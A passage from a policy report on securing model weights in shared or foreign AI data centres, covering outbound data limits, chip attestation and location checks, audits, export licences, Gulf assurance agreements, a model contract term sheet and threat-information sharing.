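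The limit on outbound data is the most convincing part, because it works even if nobody notices the intruder. It relies on the weights being much larger than anything the enclave legitimately needs to send out. However, Thiergart and colleagues accept that the limit may make training across several sites infeasible. They suggest carrying a day's training updates between sites on physical drives, but call this speculative. The UAE's planners want to spread computing over several sites to survive air attacks, so a developer may have to choose between protecting a training run from theft and protecting it from bombing.

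The draft's rules for premises borrow from the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with sound insulation, and a pair of interlocking doors stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a spy can pick up, so the racks in the enclaves must weaken them by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Only staff in the top vetting tier may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

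The draft has several gaps that matter for shared compute. Its network has no publicly accessible parts, so it suits training and research inference but not serving the public. The company's own security chief approves the site, whereas a government agency approves intelligence facilities. The task force asks how much this self-certification is worth, and a foreign partner would have good reason to ask for an outside assessor. The task force also leaves open how to vet staff who are not American citizens to an equivalent standard, which is a serious omission for a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The draft's most important control, the outbound limit, cannot yet be tested because the draft gives neither a figure for it nor a frequency for testing it.

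A different approach is to build specialised data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, describes sites that only run finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and very few people allowed in. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, think of such a data centre as a factory and argue that adding controls to a general-purpose site has "limited upside". RAND says that builders could make these sites today with proven technologies, though its next recommended step is detailed design and prototyping. That claim is broadly consistent with the five-year estimate, because running one unchanging model for a few officials is much easier than protecting a laboratory whose researchers rewrite their code every day. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so most commercial work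 would still need a more flexible standard.

### Writing the standard in phases

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes to start with what companies can already do. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank, and its report draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. The first phase would set down current best practice, and later phases would add protection until the standard could stop sophisticated state attackers. NIST's computer security division would write it with several partners:

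- the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is also part of NIST
- the defence and homeland security departments
- the National Security Agency's AI Security Center
- industry

Governments could then cite the standard in their purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are.

The case for introducing the standard in phases is that companies are building now, and building security in from the start is cheaper than adding it later. The risk is that they will build to the first phase and treat the rest as optional. NIST could reduce this risk by publishing the later requirements that take longest to meet with the first phase. Operators would then know to leave room for shielding, or to ask their chip suppliers for particular features, long before they had to comply.

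NIST has begun part of this work. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft from July, still found no established standard specifically for AI data centres. Their draft covers the computing environment, such as user access, storage and monitoring, but leaves the building, power and cooling controls, staff and supply chain to separate work. A site could therefore follow all the draft's advice and still be open to physical intrusion.

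Several organisations are starting to fill this gap. NIST's (2026) programme for a workshop that month included talks on a RAND standard for SL3, a CAISI framework, the SL5 overlay and a companion overlay for premises. A speaker from the University of Bristol described using the British government's general cyber framework for an AI supercomputer. The European standards body ETSI has issued requirements for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. For individual devices, the Open Compute Project, an industry group, published requirements in January 2026 to go with its existing hardware auditing scheme, as Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains.

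The parties may soon have too many standards. An operator with an American developer, European customers and a Gulf host could face three audits that check nearly the same things. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from a proven baseline and adding an overlay, at least until a dedicated standard exists. That seems the best course for SL3 and most of SL4, since auditors already know the baseline. The parties can agree on one text and keep a table that matches its clauses to those of the other standards, so that one test produces evidence for all of them.

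### Four ways to make companies comply

A standard does little if companies can ignore it. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American schemes that enforce security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It finds that a scheme needs a capable body to lead it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement, and that companies comply less consistently where any of these is weak. The report also sets out four models for governing AI developers' security.

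| Model | Who runs it | How it checks | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the US Commerce Department, under a new law | Inspections, quarterly risk reports, government break-in tests, whistleblowers | Penalties, suspension of operations, public naming |
| Authorisation for federal use | The agency behind FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for the US government | Outside auditors, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Loss of the authorisation, and with it federal business |
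| Certification by an industry consortium | Companies and other interested groups, through committees | Outside auditors, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Loss of the certificate, public naming |
| Self-regulation with closer state support | Each company | No common check; companies can ask the government for break-in tests | None |

Government enforcement is the only model that would cover every high-risk developer, and Mitch and colleagues think it has the best chance of imposing measures that could stop a foreign state. It would also cost companies the most and require Congress to pass a law.

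Authorisation for federal use does not require a law, because the government can write the conditions into its own purchasing rules. It can set high, medium and low tiers according to how sensitive the work is. A company that finds the conditions too demanding can decline federal business, which limits the burden but also gives officials a reason to keep the requirements mild.

The people who write a consortium's rules know how the machines work, and companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped to write them. But Mitch and colleagues rate the security of the consortium model only medium-low, because members could water down the standard to attract others. For shared compute, the model has another advantage, which they don't discuss: a foreign operator can join a consortium without any government having to extend its law abroad.

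Self-regulation with state support is the weakest of the four models, but it could start soonest and would not slow anyone down. The government would help write voluntary standards, share intelligence, and open its break-in testing and staff vetting programmes to developers. Companies cannot easily buy this support, so it would be worth having under any of the other models too.

The ratings are informed judgements, and no country has tried all four schemes on AI developers. The ratings also concern American developers, and the schemes give no direct power over a data centre in another country. A developer bound by one of the stricter schemes would have to impose the scheme's requirements on the foreign operator by contract. A consortium is probably good enough for SL3. At SL4 and above, companies have too little commercial reason to volunteer, and legal enforcement looks much more realistic.

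### What the checks prove

An audit shows whether the required measures were in place on the days the auditors looked. It is the only common check that covers everything, from vetting files to fire doors. However, Guo and Tomlinson warn that traditional audits are snapshots, while the models, software and data in an AI data centre change all the time. They recommend automatic, continuous records of who accessed or changed what. But the Foundation for American Innovation notes that monitoring techniques from ordinary office systems may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster. An intruder who controls the record-keeping system can also falsify the records, unless the operator sends copies to a machine the intruder cannot reach.

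In a red-team test, hired or official attackers try to break in. A break-in proves that the site has an exploitable weakness, but a failed attempt only makes one less likely. Suppose the parties think there is a 50 per cent chance that a site has such a weakness, and a 60 per cent chance that a team would find it if it exists. One clean test lowers the chance of a hidden weakness to about 29 per cent, and three lower it to about 6 per cent. This assumes that the tests are independent, but the same team using the same methods will tend to miss the same weakness every time.

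State agencies are the best testers for SL4 and SL5 because they know how other states attack, but they have reasons to hold back. An agency that uses its best secret technique in a test reveals it to the company, so a clean result may only mean the site withstood the techniques the agency was willing to show. The host state has to consent to tests at a foreign site, and it may not want another country's spies practising on its territory. A joint team from both countries might be acceptable, although each side would probably hold back even more. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities. Some of Gekker's team stand to gain from this, but specifications would also help buyers tell a serious test from a token one.

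Attestation lets a developer check remotely that a chip is genuine and running approved software, without relying on the operator's word. When the chip starts up, it records a fingerprint of its software. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key built in at the factory. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. If the signature is genuine and the fingerprint matches an approved version, the developer's server can release the key that decrypts the model weights.

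Attestation proves that a genuine chip started with approved software. It doesn't show that the software is free of flaws, or that the factory didn't build in a backdoor. Thiergart and colleagues also describe attacks that combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation could. They report a more serious problem for shared compute, which is that the makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection also depends on a separate processor in the host computer. A foreign operator has both the chips and the host computers in its building, so today's attestation is weakest against the party the developer most needs to check. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked hardware protection for models while they run fourth in importance, which seems right given how much remote checking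 depends on it.

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. For a server in Abu Dhabi, that range includes Tehran. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting its key and answering from somewhere closer.

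Location checks are therefore good at showing that a chip is still in roughly the right area, but they cannot identify the building or who is using the chip. If Moonshot did use Blackwell chips in Thailand remotely, as the White House science adviser alleged, a perfect location check would have shown only that the chips were in Thailand. When a chip stops responding, someone has to visit the data centre to find out why. The chip is more likely to be broken than stolen, since hardware in the largest data centres fails daily, and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson.

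### Accepting another country's certificate

If every state insists on doing its own checks, an operator will spend much of its time hosting inspectors. Governments have partly solved this problem for products such as firewalls and smart cards through the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. A manufacturer states what its product protects against, a licensed laboratory tests the claim, and a national body reviews the work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, around 30 states accept certificates from other members, though only some of them issue their own. The issuing bodies also undergo periodic checks by their counterparts in other member states.

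The standard has seven assurance levels, which measure how deeply the evaluators examined a product. In 2014 the members lowered the general limit on the certificates they accept from level 4 to level 2, but kept it at level 4 for products tested against detailed requirements that the members had written together.

Acceptance stops there because states need to be confident that another country's laboratory would reach the same result as their own. Laboratories follow a common published method at low levels, but at higher levels the result depends more on the evaluators' skill and which attacks they know. Evaluators also need a product's detailed design, which its maker may not want to send abroad, and the best attack methods may be state secrets. Governments use the most thoroughly examined products to protect their own secrets, so they are reluctant to rely on a foreign agency's judgment.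 A smaller group of European states accepted higher levels for smart cards and similar devices, where their laboratories had built up expertise and mutual trust.

AI data centres will probably follow the same pattern. Many states could accept a common SL3 certificate if they had written the tests together. At SL4, acceptance might extend only to a few close allies, and at SL5 a developer's home government will almost certainly want to inspect the site itself. A certificate needs to give both the security level, which is how strong an attacker the site should withstand, and the assurance level, which is how thoroughly someone has checked this. Otherwise, a data centre could claim SL5 based only on a questionnaire.

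A data centre is also harder to certify than a firewall. Every copy of a firewall should be the same, but a data centre changes whenever its operator hires a technician or replaces a rack. Certificates for its chips and encryption devices can last for years, and other countries can accept them fairly easily. A certificate for the whole site would need frequent renewal, and the state that issues it may be among those that could try to steal from the site.

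### From "adequately protected" to four clauses

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips in a foreign data centre for its own research, under a contract that says "weights must be adequately protected". The weights take up 2 terabytes, but the engineers think a thief could compress them to half a terabyte and still have a useful model. The figures here are illustrative, and a real contract would need its own.

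The limit on outbound data is the size of the smallest useful copy divided by the time that a theft should take. For a copy of half a terabyte and a theft that should take at least a year, the limit is about 16 kilobytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows 4,000 tokens per second, or 80 answers at once if the model writes each at 50 tokens per second. This might be enough for a research group, but it is too little for a public chatbot. If the parties were confident of detecting an intruder within 30 days, they could allow twelve times as much.

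| Clause | Test | The site fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read or copy the weights without two approvals, one from the operator and one from the developer's staff outside the host state | Every quarter, testers with only one approval try every known route to the weights | Any attempt succeeds, or the records show access without both approvals |
| Hardware limits all data leaving the weight enclave to 16 kilobytes per second | Testers with full control of the machines inside try to send out a dummy file for 24 hours | More than 1.4 gigabytes gets out |
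| Only registered chips that pass attestation receive the key to the weights | Testers try an unregistered chip and one with altered software; before delivery is accepted, a laboratory examines 300 chips at random | Either chip receives the key, or the laboratory finds tampering |
| Nobody is ever alone in the room with the weights, and guards reach it within five minutes of an alarm | Inspectors compare door records with video for seven random days and set off ten unannounced alarms | Anyone was alone, or any response took longer than five minutes |

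Requiring approval from outside the host state means that a local manager who receives a secret order cannot carry it out alone. If somebody has tampered with one in every hundred of the 10,000 chips, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad chip. If a spy has altered only one chip, the chance falls to 3 per cent, so the outbound limit has to contain whatever that chip does.

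The limit on outbound data in turn depends on the guards, because half a terabyte fits on a thumb-sized drive and a technician could bypass the limit in an afternoon by carrying one out. The testers should also try to take a drive past the guards.

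## Writing the agreements between states, operators and developers

A security clause binds only the parties that sign it. A foreign operator can promise a developer that guards will reach the model weights within five minutes of an alarm, but neither company can promise that the host state's police will stay out or that the supplier state will keep licensing chips. Shared compute therefore needs several agreements, each with its own signatories and means of enforcement. One is the assurance agreement, in which an operator or host state makes a binding promise to meet security conditions in return for chips, models or investment.

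| Layer | Whom it binds | What someone can enforce | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or declaration | States | Under a treaty, whatever remedies it contains; under a declaration, nothing in law | Inspections, if the states agreed to them; otherwise intelligence and diplomacy |
| Export licence | The exporter, and anyone who later receives or passes on the chips | Fines, prosecution and refusal of further chips | Company records and reports; visits that the host state allows |
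| Assurance agreement | The operator or host state that makes the promise | Damages, and loss of whatever it got in return | Audits and records that the agreement provides for |
| Commercial contract | The companies | Damages, suspension and termination | Tests, access logs and attestation |

Suppose an operator in the Gulf secretly rents 1,000 advanced chips to a Chinese developer. The operator has probably broken its contract with the American developer that uses the same building, any assurance agreement it signed, and American export rules. Its government may not have broken any commitment, because a declaration rarely requires a state to police its companies.

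### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to protect AI supply chains, has produced declarations but no treaty. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). By June 2026 it had about twenty participants, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden among them.

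On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. The signatories agree to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, communications and energy supplies, and sensitive technologies, including software and knowledge whose theft would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. These definitions are broad enough to cover data centres and model weights, though the text mentions neither. The declaration calls AI "super intelligence", the American government's official term since an executive order by President Trump.

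Nothing in the declaration obliges a signatory to do anything by a particular date. It has no inspections, penalties or procedure for disputes, and Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* describes it as a non-binding political understanding that allocates no money. The signatories' one plan for action is to set up working groups, and the State Department lists five proposed ones:

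- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

Officials discussed what these groups could deliver over the next six months, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The last two groups matter most for shared compute. The declaration doesn't define "safe harbors", so the term may not mean legal protection for companies that share information about attacks.

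Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were also expected to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Anews. The report cited Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative. The four seem not to have signed by early December. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, still counts ten signatories, though a small website's count is weak evidence. Key4biz reports that Brussels had reservations about the vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the possible effect on the EU's freedom to regulate.

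Membership doesn't settle disputes over exports either. The Dutch trade minister signed up to Pax Silica in June 2026, the same week his government was lobbying against an American bill to let Washington block some of ASML's sales to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on a Sunday, and the next day the American agency that licenses exports released a rule naming it as one of five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

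The declaration could still be useful as a first draft. The amendment to the nuclear material convention took almost eleven years to enter into force, while Pax Silica produced the declaration in less than a year. If the security working group wrote specific duties for host states, such as reporting missing chips, governments could later put those duties into licences or a treaty.

### American export licences

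An export licence is permission from the supplier state to send particular goods to a particular recipient, usually with conditions. American rules on advanced chips still apply after delivery, covering resale and transfers within the recipient's country. But American officials can't search a foreign data centre themselves, so they depend heavily on records that companies keep. The conditions in individual licences are mostly confidential, so one host can't easily find out what another has accepted.

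The Biden administration tried to set the conditions in a general rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule divided countries into tiers, with 18 at the top, and limited how many advanced chips most of the others could receive. It also introduced an export control on the weights of advanced models, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. Data centre companies could get more chips by becoming "validated end users", which meant accepting security conditions and limits on where they put their computing power.

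The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the withdrawal also removed the control on model weights and the programme for validated data centres. Foreign operators therefore have no published American security standard they can meet to get easier access to chips.

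The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mainly concerns who uses a data centre. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Computing used only for commercial recommendations, such as those in online shops, is exempt.

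The rule blocks several obvious ways to avoid it. An operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected sites, because linked data centres count as one. Renting to a middleman doesn't avoid the rule either, because it also covers customers who train models for a Chinese company. If a site starts serving such companies after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs permission. Exporters must warn recipients of this in advance, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. Operators that already serve these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

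One gap seems to remain. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It couldn't combine the chips for a single training run without making the sites "linked", but it could use each group separately to serve customers or generate training data.

Finding a breach depends largely on the operator's honesty. Exporters must ask the data centre about its customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the operator won't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A convincing lie would not trigger that presumption. The bureau has threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions or a worse export status, which gives host governments a reason to check for themselves.

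Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face an additional licence requirement for advanced chips, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report every month. Moonshot allegedly used Blackwell chips in Thailand remotely, and both parts of the rule address that case.

The UAE has easier terms. In July 2026 the bureau moved it into a group of countries that usually contains close allies. The bureau kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips but exempted approved recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists these as Emirati government agencies, the Emirati firms G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, which include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle but not Anthropic.

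The two Emirati firms' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or pass a case-by-case review. Other Emirati firms can apply for the same review, though National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process undefined. The expiry date preserves some of the leverage that a supplier state normally loses once it delivers the chips, because G42 will still want new ones in 2027. It also makes it hard for G42 to promise customers capacity after April of that year.

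### The Microsoft and G42 assurance agreement

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. G42 had worked with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, and CSIS attributes its later divestment from Chinese technology to American pressure.

The two companies backed the investment with what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The companies developed it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments but, despite its name, made the security promises themselves. They committed to comply with American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. The full text is not public, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' account of it.

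Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could enforce G42's promises through arbitration in London. The American government could then hold Microsoft, a familiar firm, responsible and press it to act against G42, without depending on Emirati courts. But Microsoft would have to bring a case against a partner that it partly owns and wants business from. Arbitration can also take months or years, and damages wouldn't recover stolen weights.

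The export licence probably gave Microsoft a stronger incentive to supervise its site in the UAE than the prospect of suing G42 did, because Microsoft could lose future licences if it failed. In December 2024 Axios reported that the United States had allowed Microsoft to send advanced chips to the site, on condition that it kept out people who worked for organisations based in China. Microsoft later said that by the end of the Biden administration it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country. In September 2025 it received licences for the equivalent of another 60,400.

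The agreement is therefore a useful model for dividing responsibility but a poor one for public accountability. Other host states can't copy its clauses, and nobody outside it can check whether the parties have kept them.

### What followed the 2025 Gulf deals

Plans grew much larger during President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, when the American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, a commitment that Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* links to the chip approvals. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

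Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain, a company backed by the Saudi state, with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. The US and Saudi governments did not sign a formal AI partnership until November.

Licences came later and covered fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. G42's limit was about a third of the 100,000 chips that Reuters had reported as its share for a single year. CSIS writes that both approvals were conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. The approvals do not show how many chips arrived. In Abu Dhabi, the first phase of the campus was still under construction in September 2026.

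The delay between the announcements and the licences gave the United States time to attach conditions, but it left the Gulf companies planning buildings without knowing how many chips they could put in them. An agreement between governments could reduce this uncertainty by linking each batch of chips to a security test, so that the operator knows what it must do to receive the next one.

### Contracts between companies

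The commercial contract sets most of the daily rules, such as who may enter a room and how quickly the operator must report a problem, but the compensation it provides seldom matches the loss. Cloud providers commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. If a developer pays an operator $100 million a year and loses $1 billion to a theft, such a cap leaves $900 million uncompensated. A higher cap helps only if the operator or its insurer can pay.

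The developer's fastest remedy is to shut down its model, which it can do without going to court. The shutdown takes at most a day if the developer holds the keys to the weights outside the host state and the approved software stops unless it receives a new key every day. The contract should say when the developer may do this, because an operator that has built a site around one customer needs protection if that customer wants to leave for a cheaper supplier.

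European governments have written some of these rules into law. A 2021 EU regulation governs the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers together with participating countries. The Joint Undertaking owns the most powerful machines, and the EU pays up to half of their purchase price. A computing centre in an EU member state runs each of these machines under a hosting agreement. The EU's share of the computing time reflects its share of the costs and can't exceed half. The centre must submit an annual audit report and data on how it used the time. The EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over disputes about the agreement.

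This gives the partners one owner for each of these machines and one court, both of which the Gulf arrangements lack. It works because every hosting centre is already subject to EU law, so a developer could not copy it unchanged for a site in Abu Dhabi. The regulation is much more detailed about dividing computing time than about stopping spies. The EU also still depends on the supplier state, for example for the roughly 24,000 Nvidia processors in JUPITER, the EuroHPC machine in Germany.

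### The fear of being cut off

The supplier state worries that its chips will help a rival, either because someone smuggles them out or because the rival gains influence over the host. CSIS adds that a host could use chips approved for civilian work to start a military programme or to extend surveillance of its own people. Counting the chips wouldn't detect either use, which is one reason American rules now require so much information about customers.

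Strict conditions could also drive hosts towards China, which does not tightly regulate its chip exports, according to CSIS. This alternative looks limited at present, since Huawei reportedly can't supply enough chips even to DeepSeek, let alone to a large campus in the Gulf.

The host state has the opposite worry, that it will pay for buildings and power stations and then lose access to the chips or models. This worry isn't limited to the Gulf states. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in December 2026 that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She wanted Europe to invest where the risks of dependency were greatest.

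The American government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is the best test so far of whether this fear is reasonable. Officials believed they had found a critical jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They told the company to stop running both. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to recall Fable 5, arguing that the flaws were limited and that no model could be completely immune. The Commerce Department then used export controls to block foreign users' access, and Anthropic took the models off the market entirely.

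Emergency calls between Anthropic and senior officials calmed the dispute. The company sent researchers to the Commerce Department to work on fixes and on common criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is. White House officials told Politico about these talks while the controls were still in force. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, within three months of the June controls. The release alone doesn't show when the government lifted those controls or what the company promised in return.

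The case confirms that host states can be cut off without any misconduct on their part. The dispute was between an American company and its own government, yet foreign customers lost access, including those in allied countries. A contract with Anthropic would probably not have protected them, since companies can't promise to break export law and their contracts usually excuse them when a government forbids performance.

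But the case doesn't show that the United States would single out a particular host, because the controls applied to foreign users in general and American customers lost the models too. It also concerned models, which a developer can withdraw immediately. Installed chips would normally keep working, and a host could use them to run another company's model or an open-weight one. Hosts should therefore plan for losing a leading model at short notice for weeks or months, and treat the loss of an entire data centre as less likely.

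Protection against theft makes this problem worse. Keeping the keys to the weights abroad guards against secret orders from the host state, but it also lets the supplier state order the developer to withhold the keys. A host that accepts this arrangement needs something in return, such as a guaranteed fallback model that doesn't depend on the keys.

### A model term sheet

The following terms assume an American developer, a foreign operator and a host state that wants good relations with both the United States and China. The companies would put the terms in their contract, but the host state's promises need a separate agreement with the supplier state, because a contract between two companies can't bind either government. The periods and quantities are starting points for negotiation.

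| Clause | Proposed term | Who must promise it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The operator identifies the ultimate owner of every customer and reports monthly on any that uses more than 100 advanced chips. Use of the weights needs one approval from the operator and one from the developer's staff outside the host state. | Operator and developer |
| Staff | Both companies vet everyone who can enter the weight rooms or change their software. Either can refuse a person without giving a reason. The host state decides on work permits for the developer's staff within 30 days. | Operator, developer and host state |
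| Inspection | Inspectors whom both governments accept visit every quarter, and up to four more times a year without notice. They may see chips, access records and exits, but not other customers' data. | Operator and host state |
| Notification | The operator tells the developer within 24 hours of a suspected theft, a missing chip or a government demand for access. The developer tells the operator equally fast if its own government may restrict the model. | All four parties |
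| Suspension | The developer can withhold keys at once if it suspects theft. For other breaches, the operator has 30 days to fix the problem. If the supplier state restricts a model, it gives written reasons and reviews the decision every 30 days. | Developer and supplier state |
| Exit | Either company can leave with 12 months' notice. The operator erases the weights while inspectors watch. The chips go to an approved buyer or keep running under inspection. | All four parties |

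The reporting threshold in the access clause is deliberately far below the roughly 750 chips at which the American rule applies, so a customer that grows from 100 chips to 600 will appear in several reports before anyone needs a licence. If the operator objects that its customers' identities are commercially sensitive, it could send the reports to the inspectors, who would tell the developer only whether there was a problem.

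Either side could abuse the power to refuse a staff member without explanation by removing a competent person it finds inconvenient. But a developer that has received a classified warning can't explain its refusal. A reasonable compromise is to move the person to other work at full pay, at the expense of the company that objected. Either side can still refuse someone in a real emergency, but having to pay discourages casual refusals.

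The host state has to sign the inspection terms because its border officers can defeat a surprise visit by delaying a visa. The agreement should give named inspectors long-term visas and count refusing them entry at the border or the site gate as a failed inspection. The host may prefer inspectors from a third country, which would also make it harder for China to present the visits as American spying.

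The notification clause will be the hardest to agree on. Host states are unlikely to give up secret orders entirely, and the supplier state can also impose them on the developer. The parties can limit the secrecy, for example by letting a judge delay notice for 14 days at a time. The operator could also send the developer a signed statement every week that it has received no demand for the weights. If the statements stop, the developer would withhold the keys. Such statements have uncertain legal force, and a government might order the operator to keep sending them, so the developer would still need to keep the keys abroad.

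The supplier state won't agree to wait 30 days when it believes a model is dangerous. Under the suspension clause, it can therefore act immediately, but should explain the decision and reconsider it regularly. Anthropic and the American government had to discuss criteria for a serious jailbreak after the controls were in place. Governments could attach such criteria to the agreement in advance. During a suspension, the developer could keep an older, approved model available for hospitals and public services.

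The agreements need smaller penalties for smaller breaches. Late reports could delay the next shipment of chips, and a failed inspection could stop the developer from sending new models until the operator passes another. If the only penalty were closing the site, the developer would rarely impose it, since it would lose its own computing power too.

Exit terms are easier to negotiate before the operator has bought anything. The 12 months give the developer time to build capacity elsewhere and the operator time to find another customer, though neither may be enough for a very large site. The duty to allow inspections should continue for as long as the advanced chips remain in the building, even after the developer has left. Otherwise, an operator that wanted to rent the chips to an unapproved customer could avoid inspections by ending the contract first.

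## Sharing threat information

A notification clause requires a data centre operator to warn the developer whose model it hosts. It does not require the operator to warn rival developers, which may be the intruder's next targets, or other data centres with the same equipment. In banking, electricity and several other sectors, firms share such warnings through a membership body called an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). AI developers have only some parts of such a system so far.

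### How a sharing body works

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) collects reports from its members, checks them, removes anything that could identify the victim and sends the rest to everyone else. Much of this information is threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack that others can search for, such as an address or file fingerprint. If one bank finds a malicious program on its network, a thousand others can look for the same file that afternoon.

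Members of a sector's information-sharing group are usually companies that own or run the sector's systems. They sign a confidentiality agreement, and many pay a fee. Admission has to be selective, because anyone who reads the warnings learns what the defenders have noticed. A spy with access could see that the members had discovered one of his servers and could then move to another.

The ISAC's analysts keep the warnings usable. If a member received 50,000 indicators a day and one in a thousand also matched harmless traffic, it would get at least 50 false alarms a day, and its staff would soon stop looking at the alarms. Analysts remove the worst indicators and add context, such as which group uses a program and what that group does next. They may also notice that the same intruder caused two minor incidents at different companies.

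Each warning has a label that limits what recipients may do with it. Most sharing bodies use the Traffic Light Protocol, which has four colours:

- Red is only for the people who receive it directly, for example in a meeting.
- Amber is for the recipient's organisation and those of its clients who need to know. A stricter version leaves out the clients.
- Green is for the wider community of defenders but not the public.
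- Clear is for anyone.

The protocol is not law, so it depends on members' agreements and the threat of exclusion. It also suits shared compute poorly, because a company that receives an amber warning may share it with its own staff and the clients it protects, but not with its suppliers. An American developer warned about a group that breaks into data centres in the Gulf would need the source's permission before warning the data centre operator that guards its model.

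Computers can exchange indicators much faster than people can. The STIX standard gives every indicator the same structure, including what to look for, when it expires and how confident the source is. A companion standard, TAXII, carries the indicators from one organisation's server to another's. The recipient's software can then search its records for them within minutes. Gekker and colleagues want to extend STIX and TAXII to cover attacks on model weights, training systems and the machines that run models, which the existing formats don't describe well.

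The ISAC and the government also share information with each other. Some ISAC staff in the United States hold security clearances, so officials can show them classified intelligence and agree with them on a version that members can see. The government might release the address of a hostile server but not how it found the server. In return, the ISAC can report that ten members have seen the same attack without naming them.

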